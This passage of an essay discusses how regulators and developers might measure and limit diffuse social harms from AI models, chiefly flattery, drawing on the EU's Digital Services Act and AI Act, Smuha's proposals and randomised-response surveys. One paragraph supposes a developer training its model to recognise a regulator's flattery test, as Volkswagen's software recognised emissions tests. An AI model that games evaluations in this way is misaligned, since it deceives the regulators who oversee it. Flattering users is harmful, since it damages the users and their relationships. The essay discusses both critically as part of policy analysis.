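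Hospitals go further with antibiotic stewardship, in which specialists review prescriptions, restrict certain drugs and advise colleagues. Davey and colleagues (2017), in a Cochrane review, found that such programmes shortened treatment by about two days without increasing deaths. It is less certain whether they reduce resistance. Baur and colleagues (2017) found about half as many infections and carriers of one major group of resistant bacteria in hospitals with a programme, but this finding came largely from comparing hospitals before and after a programme began, when much else may have changed. National results in Finland and Britain were mixed, as described earlier.

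A tax on every word an AI model writes would be a poor equivalent of a carbon tax, because it would fall equally on flattery and on spreadsheet formulas. A regulator could instead use the earlier test with 100 family quarrels to count how often a model tells both siblings that they are right, and set a limit. A developer would then have a reason to train its model to recognise the test, as Volkswagen's software recognised an emissions test, so the regulator would have to keep changing the quarrels and check them against real use.

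### The benefits nobody can trace

Anyone who taxes untraceable harms also has to consider untraceable benefits. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, apply a standard point from economics to AI companies. A company gains little by preventing harm to people who aren't its customers, or by benefiting them, so it does too little of both.

Suppose an assistant persuades a man with a persistent cough to see a doctor, who finds tuberculosis and treats it. A colleague who would have caught it stays well and never hears about the conversation. She is as hard to identify as the sister who didn't get a phone call, and she has no more reason to write to the company. If the assistant does outsiders 2 units of harm and 3 units of good per user, a tax of 2 units, based only on the harm, would discourage use that deserves a subsidy of 1.

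This is a serious objection to any rule based only on harms, and it applies equally to a company that advertises vague benefits to humanity. Both kinds of effect should be put to the same test. A comparison group shows the net result for whatever researchers measure, so a study of lost friendships should also count new ones. The net result doesn't settle everything, because the people who gain and the people who lose may be different, and cheaper spreadsheets for some do little to compensate a grandmother who is lonely. But a regulator who hasn't looked for the benefits can't know whether a restriction will leave people better off.

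### Duties to look for harm

Some laws require companies to look for harm to society before anyone has shown that it exists. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Once the European Commission designates such a service, its owner must assess every year whether the service endangers public health, elections, children or people's mental well-being, among other things. The owner must also reduce the risks it finds and pay for an independent audit. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

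The Act also gives researchers a right to data. Since October 2025, researchers approved by national authorities can request non-public data to study such risks. This access matters because diffuse harms are often visible only to someone who can compare millions of users.

Enforcement has started with the duty to provide information. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against the social network X, for a misleading system of blue check marks, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. In February 2026 it dealt more directly with a diffuse harm, provisionally finding that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback and personal recommendations broke the law. The Commission said TikTok had not properly assessed how this design might affect users' well-being. Officials did not have to identify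 an injured user in either case.

The EU's AI Act places similar duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Act gave the Commission power to fine them from August 2026. The legal definition of these risks, quoted by Uuk and colleagues, includes foreseeable negative effects on "the society as a whole". Their review found that scholars describe such risks as mostly cumulative and seldom due to a single source, which is close to a description of diffuse harm.

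In practice the Act will probably focus on other dangers. The definition covers only risks specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", and flattery isn't one of those, since small, old models flatter people too. A code of practice from July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply, names four risks that they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. The last is the closest to the cases discussed here. These priorities are defensible, because a catastrophe would be worse than people apologizing slightly less often, but they leave the study of slow harms voluntary.

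### Oversight without proof of injury

Smuha proposed a more complete system in 2021, before the AI Act became law. Environmental law had faced the same difficulty, since the damage from pollution is often small for each person and appears years later, and she borrowed three mechanisms from it:

- Developers and users of risky systems would have to publish an assessment of the likely effects on society, and the public could comment on it.
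- A public agency would track what AI does to interests such as equality and the rule of law, as the European Environment Agency does for air and water.
- Anyone could obtain information about the AI systems that public authorities use, take part in decisions about them, and go to court if an authority ignored the rules, without having to prove any personal harm.

Smuha's third proposal departs furthest from the American rule on standing. The 6,332 people with false alerts could not claim damages because nobody had seen their files, but her system would let someone with no file at all challenge a government office that had installed such software without an assessment. She also suggested extending these rights to private systems that shape public life.

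Smuha criticised the first draft of the AI Act for looking at each system in isolation, even though harm might come from many systems used over a long time. She also noted that citizens could not complain to the authorities. The final Act lets anyone complain if they have grounds to think a company has broken it, but it contains nothing like a general right to sue on society's behalf.

A harm without victims could be used to justify any restriction. Somebody can always imagine that a new product will slowly corrupt the young, and an absence of complaints won't prove them wrong. Smuha's right to go to court limits this risk because it concerns whether an authority followed the procedure, not whether the feared harm is real. But a determined opponent can still use the procedure to delay a project. Environmental reviews, for example, have delayed railways and wind farms whose benefits were themselves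 diffuse.

More burdensome restrictions should require more evidence. Evidence of a plausible mechanism, such as the experiments on flattery, seems enough to require a company to take measurements. A cap or a ban should require a measured excess, and it should lapse after a few years unless new measurements support it. UNSCEAR took a similar position on low doses of radiation, accepting precautions but advising against predicting the number of victims.

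### What monitoring costs in privacy

Researchers who study broken relationships need to know whose relationships broke. Most people would not want the company that runs their assistant to hold that information, and it might be worse for a government agency to hold it. This is a problem for both Smuha's second proposal and the Digital Services Act's rules for researchers.

Statistics offers a partial way out, because researchers need the total and not the names. In a method called randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner devised in 1965, each person secretly flips a coin before answering. Suppose the question is whether they have fallen out permanently with a close relative this year. If the coin lands heads they say yes regardless, and if it lands tails they tell the truth. If y is the share who say yes, the true share is

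p = 2y − 1

For example, if 50.5% of people say yes, 1% have really fallen out with a relative. You can learn almost nothing about a person from a "yes", since nearly everyone who says yes does so because of the coin.

The coin adds a lot of noise, however. With a true share of 1%, researchers need about 100 times as many people for the same precision. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% would take about 16 million people in each group instead of 158,000. Less drastic methods, such as letting an independent body hold the data and release only averages, lose less precision. But every method trades some privacy for precision, and the tradeoff is worst for small effects on rare outcomes, where people might reasonably prefer not to know about the harm.

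### What developers can do themselves

A developer can act without waiting for a regulator. It can ask users the same questions about their lives every year, starting before it releases a new model, and test every version of the model on the same set of quarrels. It can release a model in some towns before others, or withhold it from a small random group of users. It can also judge the rule a model follows by the rule's total effect on everyone it applies to.

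Anthropic has written a version of this last idea into the constitution for its model Claude, a document that describes how the model should think and behave. Claude often can't tell who is writing to it, so the constitution suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine to answer even if most senders mean badly, because they could do little harm with the answer.

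Suppose 1,000 people complain to a model about a sister in nearly the same words, and 600 of them are mostly in the right. Suppose also that agreeing does 1 unit of good when the sender is right and 4 units of harm to the two siblings when the sender is wrong. Agreeing with everyone then scores 600 − 1,600 = −1,000. Asking how the sister sees it scores +500 if it does half a unit of good in every case. The model can choose the better policy without knowing which of the 1,000 people it is talking to and without a complaint from any sister.

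This improves on judging one answer at a time, but the model needs a source for its numbers, and it receives no information about whether the brother called. If the harm from agreeing is set at zero, the calculation will favor agreeing with everyone. The method is much more reliable if the developer supplies figures from a holdout group or an outside study, just as a rater who knew about the blight could have rejected the red potato.

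Thinking in policies also allows a model to deliberately give different people different answers. With a blight threshold of 500 fields, an assistant could recommend red potatoes to each farmer with a probability of 45%. If the farmers all follow its advice, about 450 fields will have red potatoes, and the chance of passing 500 is less than one in 1,000. The district can expect about 100,450 sacks, nearly as many as the best possible 100,500, and the assistant doesn't need a record of what it told anyone else. A model that helps with stories could vary its suggestions for the same reason. Each writer might then get an idea slightly worse than the model's best suggestion, and a company that competes for satisfied users may not want to offer that.

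The same conflict of interest affects every check a developer runs on itself, because the developer chooses what to measure, pays for the study, and loses money if the result is bad. In 2021 a former Facebook employee leaked research that the company had kept private. In it, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Askell and colleagues note that people at technology companies often care about the effects of their products, but that competition gives a company reason to spend less on safety than it would otherwise choose.

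Developers could make their own tests more credible by announcing in advance which outcomes they will measure and how large an effect would stop a release. They could also let an outside body assign the groups and hold the results. Outsiders can measure how often an AI assistant flatters by questioning it, just as engineers exposed Volkswagen by testing its cars on the road. To find out what the flattery did to people, they also need to know who used the assistant and who didn't, and usually only the company has that information.
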